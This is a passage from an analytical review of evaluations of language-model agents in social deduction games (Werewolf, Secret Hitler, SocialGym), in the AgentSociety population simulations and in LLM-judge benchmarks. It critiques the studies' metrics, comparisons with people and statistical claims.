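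An answer key based on a strong human player's decisions can credit good moves that checking votes against the true roles would miss, such as a wolf voting out a partner to gain trust.

Song and colleagues' answer key counts only one move as correct in each situation. Suppose a wolf's partner is under suspicion. The wolf could defend him or vote against him, and either might win. If the human player voted against him, a model that defends him gets no credit, even if its plan would have worked just as often. Song and colleagues object to win rates because strong teammates can win the game for a player who decides badly. The same objection applies to their key, because it comes from players who won.

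The model may also have less information than the person it has to match. The prompts contain only public information and leave out hidden roles. A Seer who has checked someone at night can use the result when voting, but the public record given to the model may support a vote for someone else.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* instead uses raters who read whole games without knowing how the researchers trained the agent. They judge whether its beliefs followed from the evidence available at the time and whether its votes fitted its private reasoning, and they are instructed not to give high scores just because the good side won. These criteria allow more than one strategy to score well. However, the raters see the true roles, so hindsight can still influence them. A simple improvement to WereAlign would be to ask several experts each question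 and accept every answer that a fair number of them choose.

### Experts at Secret Hitler

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compares open-weight models with experienced players of Secret Hitler. In a five-player game, three players are liberals, one is a Fascist and one is Hitler. Each round, a President nominates a Chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote succeeds, the President secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and passes the other two to the Chancellor, who enacts one. Because the cards are hidden from the other players, someone who helps enact a fascist policy can claim to have had no liberal card to choose. Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected Chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted.

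The master's thesis behind the paper, *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (Bauer, 2025), defines three measures.

- Role Identification Accuracy is the share of other players' roles that an agent names correctly. "Unknown" counts as wrong.
- Deception Retention Rate is how often others fail to identify an agent on the fascist side. "Liberal" and "unknown" count as full successes, and confusing the Fascist with Hitler counts as half.
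- Game State Impact Rate is the average change that an agent's actions make to a score of which side is ahead. The score runs from −1 to 1 and combines factors such as policies passed, cards left and the danger of electing Hitler.

If four guesses about the Fascist are "liberal", "unknown", "Hitler" and "Fascist", the retention rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 62.5%. An agent that says nothing could score well, because nobody would have a reason to suspect it. The guesses came from Llama 3.3 70B reading the record, so the rate measures how well agents fool that model. Some failures happened because the harness cut off Qwen 3 32B's private reasoning before the end, which sometimes made it appear in the public chat, rather than because the agent lied badly.

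The table compares the five models with human players in about 1,000 games from an online Secret Hitler site. The last two columns show the average game length in rounds and how often players voted for a proposed government.

| Player | Wins as liberal | Wins as Fascist | Wins as Hitler | Rounds | "Yes" votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% | 7.6 | 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% | 8.4 | 54.9% |
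| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% | 7.8 | 69.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% | 8.0 | 66.4% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% | 8.1 | 63.5% |
| People | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% | 12.9 | 53.1% |

Bauer points out that the models' win rates aren't comparable with those of human players. Each model played with four simple programs that track the other players' reputations, while people played against other people. R1 Distill's 97% win rate as Hitler shows that an agreeable player can get those programs to elect it. Experts might be more careful than the programs.

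Bauer attributes the shorter games to models being too willing to cooperate. This explanation fits Gemma 3 27B poorly, since the model voted "yes" about as often as people did and its games were still a third shorter. The programs in the other four seats probably had a large effect on game length. Also, most of the human games had seven players, and Hitler doesn't know who the Fascists are in games of that size.

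The paper concludes that models are poor deceivers, partly because their actions on the fascist side hurt their own team. Yet three of the five models had slightly positive impact scores as the Fascist. Four had negative scores as Hitler, but they won about 80% or more of their games in that role. The measure may count moves that build trust as mistakes. For example, if Hitler passes a liberal policy to look harmless, the move appears to help the liberals, but it also improves Hitler's chances of becoming Chancellor.

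The study also replays human games from one round before the end and checks whether a model votes as the expert did. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the expert in 60–62% of cases, a random player in 54%, and a program with fixed rules from a popular strategy guide in 85–87%. The ranges depend on how strictly one matches the proposed governments. Bauer takes this as evidence that language models can't yet beat rule-based players at critical decisions. But the program's liberals always vote "yes", so high agreement with experts evidently doesn't require reasoning about who is lying. The replay also left out R1 Distill, the strongest model in full games, and ran Qwen without its reasoning mode.

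### Which people, and under what conditions

The three studies differ in nearly everything that could affect a comparison with people.

| | Mafia transcripts | Televised Werewolf | Secret Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 28 human, 35 model | More than 80 human | About 1,000 human, at least 100 per model |
| People | Paid crowd workers | Players on a television show | Experienced online players |
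| Medium | Typed chat | Speech for people, transcripts for models | Typed chat |
| Limits on talk | Two and a half minutes a day | Limited speaking time for people | One message per agent in each discussion round |

The Mafia study concludes that models deceive better than people, and the Secret Hitler study concludes that they deceive worse, but neither study had a model try to deceive a person. Both conclusions could still be right, because a model might fool crowd workers who type six words at a time and fail against experts. The Mafia results support a narrower claim, that GPT-4-Turbo found GPT-4o's mafia about as hard to identify as human ones, or slightly harder. The Secret Hitler results show that some open-weight models vote differently from experts near the end of a game, but they don't show that the models' votes lose more often.

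WereAlign can be used to rank models by how often they make the same choice as a successful player on a television show. The people on the show could also hear hesitation and watch faces, while the models had only the words but could reason about them for longer. Showing that a model plays Werewolf at a human level would require games in which models and people have the same information and time. It would also require specifying the kind of human player, since beating professionals is very different from beating crowd workers.

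## Simulated populations: AgentSociety

A simulated population has no winner, so researchers evaluate the agents' collective behaviour instead of a player or a team. They check whether hundreds or thousands of agents, each going about its own day, together reproduce a pattern known from real societies, such as when people in a town stop travelling as a hurricane approaches. Agents that are believable individually can still behave unrealistically as a group.

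Social scientists simulated populations long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, Thomas Schelling showed how the preferences of individual households can produce segregated neighbourhoods. Anyone can read the rules of such an agent-based model, but critics found them too crude to represent people. A language-model agent decides what to do from a description of its situation, so researchers don't have to write a rule for every case.

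In *AgentSociety* (2025), Piao, Yan and colleagues describe a simulator of city life that they built at Tsinghua University. They revised the paper in April 2026, and their article appeared online in the journal *iFuture* that July.

### What drives an agent

Each agent has a fixed profile (name, age, gender, education and personality) and a changing status, which includes its money, relationships and current needs. The needs follow Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological theory in which hunger and rest come before safety, and safety before company. Going to work counts as meeting the need for safety. The agent also tracks its emotions by choosing a word for its mood, writing a sentence about it, and rating sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise from 0 to 10. Its attitude to a topic such as gun control is also a number from 0 to 10.

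Each agent has two linked memory streams. One records events with their time and place, and the other records what the agent thought of them. After each action, the agent receives feedback from the harness on whether the action succeeded, then updates its memory, emotions and attitudes before deciding what to do next.

The language model doesn't make every decision. When an agent wants to go out, it settles on a type of place, such as a café, and on how far it will travel given its age, the weather and the traffic. A formula that geographers call a gravity model then picks the café. The probability that an agent at $i$ goes to place $j$ is

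$$P_{ij}=\frac{S_j/D_{ij}^{\beta}}{\sum_k S_k/D_{ik}^{\beta}}$$

where $S_j$ is the attractiveness of the place, $D_{ij}$ its distance, and $\beta$ a setting for how much distance puts people off. Suppose one café has an attractiveness of 4 and is 2 km away, while another has an attractiveness of 1 and is 1 km away. With $\beta$ at 1, the weights are 2 and 1, so the agent picks the more attractive café two times in three. With $\beta$ at 2, both weights are 1 and it picks each half the time. Realistic travel patterns in AgentSociety may therefore owe as much to this formula as to the language model.

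The agents live in three connected environments. The first is a city with real roads and places, taken from map data, where agents drive, walk, or take buses and taxis. Travel takes time and money. In the social environment, agents send messages to family, friends and colleagues. They choose whom to contact partly by the strength of the relationship, which is scored from 0 to 100. A program called the supervisor can filter messages or ban accounts, as a social media platform might. In the economy, firms pay wages and adjust prices, the government taxes income, and banks pay interest. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that this economy has no unemployment, wage bargaining or detailed competition between firms, which limits what it can show about economic policy.

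### One agent's day

Piao and colleagues describe one day of an agent that is an office worker. At 08:00 the agent's main need is safety, so it commutes to the office, answers emails and attends a planning meeting. By 12:30 it is hungry. It stops at a grocery shop, compares prices, then makes and eats lunch.

At 13:30 the need for company becomes the agent's priority. The agent plans to contact someone, browses a social networking site, looks for a suitable friend and sends a message. It records its mood as gratification. Under the simulator's design, a friendly reply would strengthen the tie, while a hostile one could weaken it and upset the agent, which would affect the tone of its next message.

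The agent works on a budget in the afternoon, goes home at 18:00, cooks, plays video games and goes to bed. The timing is plausible, but the agent's thoughts often aren't. As it goes to sleep, it thinks "Resource allocation efficiency impacts systemic stability", which sounds like a management report. This hardly matters for a study of traffic, where only the journeys count. It matters more when agents persuade each other or fill in questionnaires about their mood, because the results then depend on what they write. Judging how typical this agent's day is would require comparing many such days with records of how people spend their time.

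### How large the population is

AgentSociety's best-known figures are its 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. Each agent has about 492 interactions a day, but some 466 of these are software lookups of the city's state, such as where the agent is, and only nine are messages. The 5 million interactions therefore include about 90,000 messages.

To run so many agents, the engine divides them into groups, has the agents in each group share network connections, and lets agents act without waiting for each other. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents*, increased the number to 30,000, using 24 graphics processors and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the best configuration, a round covering 300 simulated seconds took 252 seconds, so the city ran slightly faster than real time. The round took 327 seconds with half as many groups, and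 the run failed with twice as many.

These agents also hardly talked. The whole population used the messaging system about 71 times per round, which would be less than once per agent over a full day. The test shows that the engine can move 30,000 agents around a city, but a population that argues about politics would need many more calls to the language model and would run more slowly.

Piao and colleagues used at most 1,000 agents in the social experiments for which they report the number of agents. The larger figures refer to what the engine can handle, and the evidence that the agents behave like a society comes from much smaller runs.

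### The experiments and their real counterparts

| Experiment | Agents | What the researchers varied | What they compared it with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | Not given | Like-minded or opposing messages on gun control | The general idea of echo chambers | Direction only |
| Inflammatory messages | Hundreds | Wording of the messages, bans and cut ties | Earlier research on how such content spreads | Direction only |
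| Universal basic income | Not given | $1,000 a month for every agent | A cash experiment in Texas | Direction only |
| Hurricane | 1,000 | Weather updates during Hurricane Dorian | Daily trips over nine days | Similar curves, no measure of fit |
| Low-carbon travel | 200 | Campaigns by six research teams | Earlier research on social norms | Direction only |

In the polarisation experiment, agents discussed gun control. Without intervention, 39% ended up with more extreme opinions and 33% with more moderate ones. When agents received only persuasive messages that agreed with them, 52% became more extreme. Piao and colleagues interpret this as an echo chamber. But they don't report how many agents took part, and with 100 in each group, the 13-point difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is weaker still because agents who talk to each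 other aren't independent.

Among the agents that received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% switched sides, so none kept its original view or hardened it. Real people are surely more stubborn. Language models trained to be agreeable may give way to whatever argument they read last, so this result is weak evidence that showing people opposing views reduces polarisation.

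The experiment on inflammatory messages is based on the real case of a woman found chained in Xuzhou, China. The researchers introduced either neutral or emotionally charged messages about the case into a network of agents. The charged messages reached more agents and produced stronger emotions, which fits earlier research. The researchers then used a language model to detect inflammatory content and tested two remedies. Suspending accounts that repeatedly shared such content limited the spread and calmed the agents more than cutting the tie between sender and receiver did.

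Much of that advantage follows from the structure of a network. Suspending an account with 20 contacts closes all 20 routes, whereas cutting one tie leaves 19 open. Agents that forwarded messages at random might produce the same ranking. The researchers also had no data on bans from a real platform, so this part of the experiment is a prediction that nobody has checked against people.

To test universal basic income, Piao and colleagues gave agents the demographics of Texas residents and ran the economy until it settled. At step 96 they began paying every agent $1,000 a month, and over the next 24 steps they compared the results with a run without payments. Consumption rose and scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell. They say these effects resemble those of a real cash experiment in Texas, but they describe only the direction of the changes.

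The rise in consumption is unsurprising, since agents set their spending partly according to their finances. A more demanding test would compare how much of each extra dollar agents spend and how much they save with the Texas figures. The evidence on depression is weaker because the study that the researchers cite for comparison is, judging by its title, about consumption and household balance sheets. The simulation also pays everyone, whereas a real experiment pays only its participants, and paying everyone could raise prices for all agents.

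### The hurricane comparison

The hurricane experiment comes closest to a quantitative test. It gives 1,000 agents the demographics of residents of Columbia, South Carolina, and simulates 28 August to 5 September 2019, around the time of Hurricane Dorian. Before the storm, 70–90% of agents in each area travelled. This fell to about 30% during the days that the paper labels as landfall, then recovered. The researchers also plotted the simulated daily trips beside real ones from location data. Both curves fell around 30 August and rose again in early September, though they differed somewhat at the low point.

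Piao and colleagues report no measure of how well the curves fit. They also normalised both curves, which removes any difference in the overall number of trips, so agents who travelled twice as much as people could still produce a matching curve. A nine-day curve with one dip is also easy to reproduce. The agents' travel rules allow bad weather to keep them at home, so a program without a language model could probably produce a similar curve.

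The dates raise a more serious doubt. The paper labels 31 August to 2 September as landfall, but Dorian was still near the Bahamas then, and it was Labor Day weekend. The storm passed the South Carolina coast on 5 September, in the period labelled as after landfall. People in Columbia may have changed their travel because of the holiday, while the agents stayed home because their weather updates mentioned a hurricane. If so, the curves match by coincidence. Comparing the real data with other weekends that summer, and with Labor Day a year earlier, would show how much of the dip was due to the storm.

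### Campaigns without a known outcome

The revised paper also includes an experiment on low-carbon travel among 200 agents in a simulated Beijing. Six research teams each had a budget of 100,000 to change the agents' habits in one day. The teams could talk to a limited number of agents for free, put up posters for 1,000 each, or make city-wide announcements for 10,000 each. On the second day, the agents answered a survey about their environmental attitudes, and the researchers estimated the emissions from the agents' journeys.

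All six campaigns improved attitudes and reduced emissions, and the teams that changed attitudes more also tended to reduce emissions more. The most successful team relied heavily on appeals to personal moral obligation, while a team that mostly told agents what others expected of them did only moderately well. This agrees with earlier research on people. However, six teams are too few to separate the effect of the type of message from the effects of the campaigns' other differences. In addition, the survey asks agents how they would travel to a restaurant or to work, so it partly measures the same choice that agents make on their journeys.

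These campaigns were new, so the model could not have read about their results. But nobody ran them in the real Beijing, so there are no real results to compare with the simulated ones.

### Version 2 of the software

The AgentSociety documentation recommends version 2 for new projects and keeps the description of version 1 for people who maintain older ones. Version 2 has a new agent type built around the language model, environments that researchers can combine as modules, and a different way of distributing work across machines. Each run has its own workspace and produces a log that researchers can replay. The release also includes "research skills".

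The replay logs could help outsiders check a result by showing which messages an agent had read before it changed its opinion. But the new agent design may behave differently from the old one, so researchers would need to rerun the simulations before attributing the hurricane curve or the polarisation figures to version 2.

A separate package, agentsociety-benchmark, evaluates agents on urban tasks. The documentation lists it as an extension of the platform and doesn't tie it to version 2. Such task scores could show whether an agent can get around a city competently, which is separate from whether a population of these agents behaves like real residents.

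### What a match with reality can show

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that simulated interacting people with language models, including Sotopia but not AgentSociety. Fifteen of the studies relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking crowd workers or another language model whether the behaviour was believable, or arguing without numbers that a result resembles a known social pattern. By that standard, most of AgentSociety's comparisons are also subjective, and only the hurricane experiment compares simulated figures with real ones.

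Larooij and Törnberg don't think a numerical match would be enough either. They ask for operational validity, meaning that a model is accurate in the ways its purpose requires. Researchers testing a recommendation algorithm, for instance, need agents that react to posts as users do, but the studies in the review more often checked whether the agents' posts read like real ones. Similarly, an emergency planner using AgentSociety would want to know how travel changes when a warning comes a day earlier, and one dip in a curve is little evidence of that.

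A match can also come from the model's training data. That data includes text about hurricanes, cash payments and echo chambers, so an agent may stay at home in a hurricane because people in the text usually do. Such knowledge is useful if a planner only wants to know what people usually do in a storm. It becomes a problem when researchers present the result as a discovery, or trust the simulation in a situation that nobody has written about.

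Tuned prompts are another possible source. Agent-based models have so many settings that researchers can fit them to almost any data, and using language models makes the wording of every prompt another setting. In most studies in the review, researchers calibrated the agents only by adjusting prompts until the behaviour looked believable. A researcher who knows the right answer can fit the prompts to it without meaning to cheat, by adjusting them until the result looks right.

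In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the presentation of a prompt can affect agents' behaviour. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each agent's prompt described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. When the researchers presented this description as a bullet list instead of plain prose, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted Claude Haiku 4.5's rate by about 77 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 36 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by only one. With 30 runs per condition, chance can't explain the larger gaps.

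Some settings matter less. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents who posted about AI regulation. Changing how much the agents remembered, or how often they were active, had no significant effect on how much they kept to their own side. Showing them ten posts at a time rather than five raised the share of interactions within the same side from 54% to 57%. Starting with slightly more ties between like-minded agents raised it from 46% to 54%, but real networks also vary in this way, so a good simulation should be sensitive to it.

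These results make AgentSociety's 13-point echo-chamber effect hard to interpret. The effect might disappear with a different format or model, and Piao and colleagues describe no test of either. Opinions about gun control may be less sensitive to wording than choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game gives agents only two options, but someone would have to test this.

Even a match that survives such changes may have a different cause in the simulation than in society. Larooij and Törnberg point out that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it produces the pattern in society. Schelling's model produces segregation from preferences about neighbours alone, but racism and discriminatory lending also contributed to real segregation. Researchers often can't tell which mechanism they have tested when they use a language model, as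 they can with simple rules, which is why Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may aggravate the field's old problems.

### The case that the method can work

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept many of these difficulties but consider them solvable. They list five problems: simulated people are too much alike, misrepresent some groups, too often give answers that please the user, can reach humanlike answers in ways people would not, and may fail in situations unlike those in the model's training data.

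The lack of variety is clear in a game where each player asks for 11 to 20 points and gets 20 extra for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. People chose varied numbers, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20. A population of such agents could roughly match a human average and still miss the minority who start a trend or ignore a warning.

Anthis and colleagues propose remedies for each difficulty. Researchers can prompt the model with a long interview with a real person instead of a few demographic labels, or ask it to predict, as an expert, how people will behave instead of playing a person. They can also fine-tune models on data from human experiments.

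The best evidence for their optimism comes from a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. The effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. The correlation was 0.84 for laypeople and 0.82 for GPT-3.5. Experts, who made forecasts for only some of the experiments, did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4's predictions account for 83% of the variation, which is the square of the correlation, not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues report. In another study, agents built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

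Both results concern people who answer questions alone. Larooij and Törnberg excluded such studies from their review and covered only agents that respond to each other. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can predict Americans' survey answers well and still produce wrong results when 1,000 copies talk for a week, because each agent's small errors become part of what the next one reads. Good predictions for individuals are a reason to try simulating a population, but they can't replace a test of the simulated population.

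For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. Piao and colleagues go much further and offer AgentSociety as a platform for evaluating policies. Ye and colleagues would require the strongest checks for that use, because someone may act on the result.

### Telling prediction from recall

The cleanest test uses events that the model can't have read about. Researchers would fix the model, the prompts and every setting, publish the simulation's prediction, and only then collect the real data. Anthis and colleagues called for this kind of preregistration in 2025 and had not yet seen an example. Three studies they reviewed came close by testing predictions on data from after the model's training, data not yet collected, or unpublished data. Ye and colleagues later tested whether results hold under small changes in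 design, but this doesn't rule out recall, since a model can recall the same fact whatever the format of its prompt.

The next hurricane to approach an American city would be a suitable test for AgentSociety. Before the storm arrives, the researchers could publish the number of trips they expect for each day and area. An accurate forecast could not then come from recalling that storm or tuning to its data, but it could still come from the model's general knowledge that people stay at home. The simulation should therefore also beat simpler methods, such as using the average fall in travel during past hurricanes or asking the same language model directly for a forecast. If the direct forecast is as good, simulating 1,000 people adds nothing to the prediction.

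Researchers can also alter past events. *WarAgent*, one of the simulations in Larooij and Törnberg's review, models conflicts between countries. Its designers compared runs with the countries' names hidden and revealed, and added events that never happened. If agents declare the historically correct wars only when they know the names, they are probably reciting history. Similarly, the researchers could keep the name Dorian in the agents' weather updates but have the hurricane turn out to sea, and see whether the agents still stay at home.

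One could test what the language model contributes by replacing it with a simple rule, such as travelling less when the forecast is bad, while keeping the map and the gravity model. If the curve fits as well as before, the match didn't depend on the language model.

Repeating such tests is slow but possible. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, a round with 1,000 agents took about 13 seconds, so a nine-day simulation would take nine and a half hours. Thirty runs in each of three prompt formats would take about five weeks.

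## Whether different evaluations agree

A model that wins at Werewolf may also be good at haggling and at comforting a friend, or these may be separate skills. If they all depend on one general ability, the same models should rank near the top of every test. Such agreement would be evidence of construct validity, but larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two social tests could agree only because of model size. A good test of social ability should therefore agree more closely with other social tests than with tests of, say, scientific knowledge.

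Most of the studies described so far used different models, so their rankings can't be compared directly. In SocialGym, He and colleagues ran the same ten models through all 22 games, so the rankings from those games can be compared.

### One set of models in five families of games

The games fall into five families. In normal-form games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, players simultaneously choose from a few moves, usually without talking. Economic games involve dividing or trading resources. In bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, players hide cards or dice but have no secret teams. Hidden-role games are the fourth family. In social strategy games, the fifth, everything is public and players form alliances to vote each other out.

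Most of the models are small. Three are OpenAI's (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), three are versions of Google's Gemma 3, and four are Qwen models from Alibaba, the smallest with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model plays every role in the round-robin, which has 4,588 episodes. Eighteen of the games are competitive and count towards the Elo ratings.

GPT-5-mini had the highest rating in all five families, but the order of the other models differed between families. The table shows how each family's ranking correlates with the overall ranking. Reliability is the agreement between rankings from two random halves of a family's episodes, adjusted to the full amount of data.

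| Family | Competitive games | Correlation with overall ranking | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Normal-form | 4 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

If a family's ranking were just the overall ranking plus noise, its correlation with the overall ranking would be close to the square root of its reliability. For the bluffing games that would be √0.90, or 0.95, about twice the actual correlation. Noise can't explain why the bluffing games, or the normal-form games, rank the models differently. The economic ranking is less informative because the nine models below GPT-5-mini are within 64 points of each other and no two of them differ reliably.

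The choice of games partly explains the normal-form result. Two of the four competitive games in that family are Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Minority Game, in which players try to pick the less popular option. Random play is an equilibrium in both, so no strategy can beat it by much. In the normal-form games, the median model's rating was only ten points above that of a program that moves at random, compared with 205 points in the hidden-role games.

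The 0.96 correlation between the hidden-role and overall rankings overstates how well hidden-role games represent the other families, because they supply 43% of the competitive episodes behind the overall ranking. He and colleagues also averaged the five families with equal weight, and the resulting ranking correlated with the overall one at 0.96, but that average still includes the hidden-role games, where the ratings are furthest apart. Averaging the published ratings of only the other four families gives a ranking that correlates with the hidden-role ranking at about 0.65. Without GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, which lead both rankings, the correlation among the remaining eight models is about 0.3. Hidden-role results therefore identified the two strongest models but were a weak guide to how the others would do in the other families.

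### How the last-ranked model came first

Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest overall rating, yet it ranked first in Sheriff, Insider and the Minority Game.

In Sheriff, merchants declare what is in their bags and may bribe the Sheriff not to look. Bags that came with a bribe contained contraband 85% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bribed bags and usually took the money. Taking bribes earned it more gold than inspecting would have, but a smuggler who got through gained about five gold relative to the Sheriff, and the player with the most gold wins. Qwen3-1.7B almost never smuggled, and its habit of inspecting most bags happened to suit the rules. It inspected 84% of bags with a bribe and 79% of those without, so it probably hadn't worked out what a bribe implies.

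Qwen3-1.7B's success in Insider is stranger, because it came from asking poor questions. Citizens ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, while one player, the Insider, already knows the word and must help without being noticed. If nobody finds the word, everyone loses. Only 16% of the questions from Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens got a yes, compared with 39–71% for the other models, so the Insider had to name the word and gave itself away. One Citizen accused the Insider and the others copied the accusation word for word. They caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's Citizens caught the Insider in only 26% of such games, because they worked out the word together and a correct guess didn't show who the Insider was.

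Both games were scored correctly under their rules, but the scores reflected something other than social reasoning. When the outcome is verifiable, researchers still have to check how an agent won.

### The same game under other conditions

Even two evaluations of the same model in the same role can disagree. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against the other models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini's own villagers. The higher win rate mostly reflects how poor the other models were at catching werewolves. Across the six hidden-role games, a model's ratings on the two sides differed by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases, partly because the rules of some games favour one side.

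He and colleagues also replayed Werewolf games from the same starting positions without the discussion phase. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. To check that the models hadn't just lost a chance to think, they replaced each discussion turn with private reasoning, and the villagers won 22%. The gain from discussion therefore came from what other players said. Removing discussion also shrank the gap between the best and worst models' ratings from 725 points to 232.

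This is some of the best evidence that a Werewolf rating measures something about conversation. But much of the benefit of discussion may come simply from letting the Seer share what she has learned. Without discussion she can't do that, and the other villagers' votes were no more accurate than random ones. A version in which the harness announces the Seer's results but nobody can speak would show how much persuasion and judgement add.

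### What ten models can show about a correlation

He and colleagues compared the ratings with six outside benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning, ToMBench and FANToM test theory of mind, and ConfAIde and PrivacyLens test whether a model recognises that sharing private information would be inappropriate.

| SocialGym rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | ConfAIde | PrivacyLens |
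|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Normal-form | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Economic | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.61 |

The hidden-role ratings follow the theory-of-mind tests slightly more closely than the knowledge tests, as they should if the games measure social reasoning. But ten models can't establish a difference this small. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ models is

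$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With ten models, this gives a range of 0.62 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90 with ToMBench, 0.37 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, and −0.39 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.32 with PrivacyLens. A single model can also change a correlation considerably. If two rankings of ten models are identical and one model then moves four places in one of them, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.88.

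Hidden-role ratings probably correlate with both general ability and theory-of-mind scores, and it isn't clear that either correlation is stronger. The correlation with theory of mind may exist only because stronger models do better at both the games and the theory-of-mind tests.

The results for keeping secrets look more specific. He and colleagues measured how often each model kept the secret word out of its clues as a Citizen in Chameleon, and how often it kept the shared location out of the discussion in Spyfall, a similar game. These measures correlated with FANToM at 0.85 and 0.91, with PrivacyLens at 0.76 and 0.65, and with the knowledge tests at only 0.34 to 0.51. He and colleagues take this as support for using secret keeping to measure social reasoning.

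Another explanation is that the Qwen models are alike. All four leaked the location in at least 19% of their Spyfall games, and they have the four lowest FANToM scores. On MMLU-Pro, however, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B rank third and fourth. If Alibaba's training produces models that know a lot, leak secrets and do badly on FANToM, that alone could explain most of the pattern. The ten models come from three developers, and models from the same developer aren't independent observations. Adding models from several more developers would be a better test than adding more sizes of Qwen.

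A correlation can also depend on how a benchmark counts mistakes. Secret keeping in Chameleon had a correlation of −0.32 with ConfAIde scores, which would suggest that models better at keeping secrets in the game were worse at protecting privacy. But ConfAIde counts an answer as a leak if it names the person whose secret is at stake, and two Gemma models often named that person while explaining how their reply protected them. When He and colleagues rescored the same answers using only the reply itself, the correlation rose to 0.37.

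### Whether a judge agrees with the rules

SocialGym can also be used to check LLM judges, because the rules of each game determine who won. He and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B read the transcripts and score every player on Sotopia's seven dimensions. They then compared players who had finished the same competitive episode with different results. In 92.5% of the 15,501 pairs, the player who did better in the game also had the higher average score from the judge, counting a tied judgement as half. Guessing would give 50%. Leaving out the goal dimension lowered the agreement to 81.0%. The judge's average score for each model across all its games also ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as Elo did, with a correlation of 0.98.

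The judge could see the result of the game in the transcript, which makes the 92.5% much less impressive. A judge that reads that the werewolves won will naturally give them high marks for reaching their goal. The 81.0% is harder to interpret, because some of the other dimensions, such as material gains, also depend on winning. A judge that knows who won may also find the winner's behaviour more believable. Rescoring the transcripts, cut off just before the result, would show how much the judge could tell from the play.

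The check also can't test how well the judge scores social rules, a weak point of the original Sotopia judge. Nearly every player got a perfect score on social rules because deception within a game doesn't count as a violation.

### A harder test for judges

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on conversations that have no winner. In one scenario, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets his former colleague Jamie for coffee. Jamie's department is being cut, and he mentions answering emails at two in the morning. Two models each write Alex's next reply, along with notes on what the characters feel, want or believe. An evaluator then picks the better reply, or rates both as good or both as poor.

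Three experts agreed on labels for 152 such cases. The four model judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max, each chose the experts' label in 43–45% of them, while human evaluators did so in 84%. The judges' written reasons matched the experts' even less often, in 16–25% of cases, compared with 76% for the human evaluators. With 152 cases, the margin of error on a judge's accuracy is about eight percentage points, so the differences among the four judges are too small to rank them. The gap between the judges and the human evaluators is too large to be due to chance.

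The judges' 43–45% is above the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels, but a program that always chose the second reply would do as well if the 152 cases have the same mix of votes as the full dataset. In that dataset, people preferred the second reply in 44% of votes, the first in 39%, and chose "both good" or "both poor" in the remaining 17%.

The judges may still be able to tell which reply is better. Suppose a judge calls half the pairs equally good and picks the experts' favourite in four-fifths of the others. It would score 40%, plus a few points for pairs that the experts also called equally good, even though it is usually right when it chooses. Reporting accuracy only on pairs where the judge and the experts each chose a favourite would separate poor judgement from a reluctance to choose.

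The 84% may also overstate how clear the right answers are. In the full dataset, all three annotators chose the same label for 39% of pairs, and two of the three did for another 53%, so two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average. Experts checked the 152 cases further, which may have left clearer examples, so people might beat the judges by less on ordinary ones.

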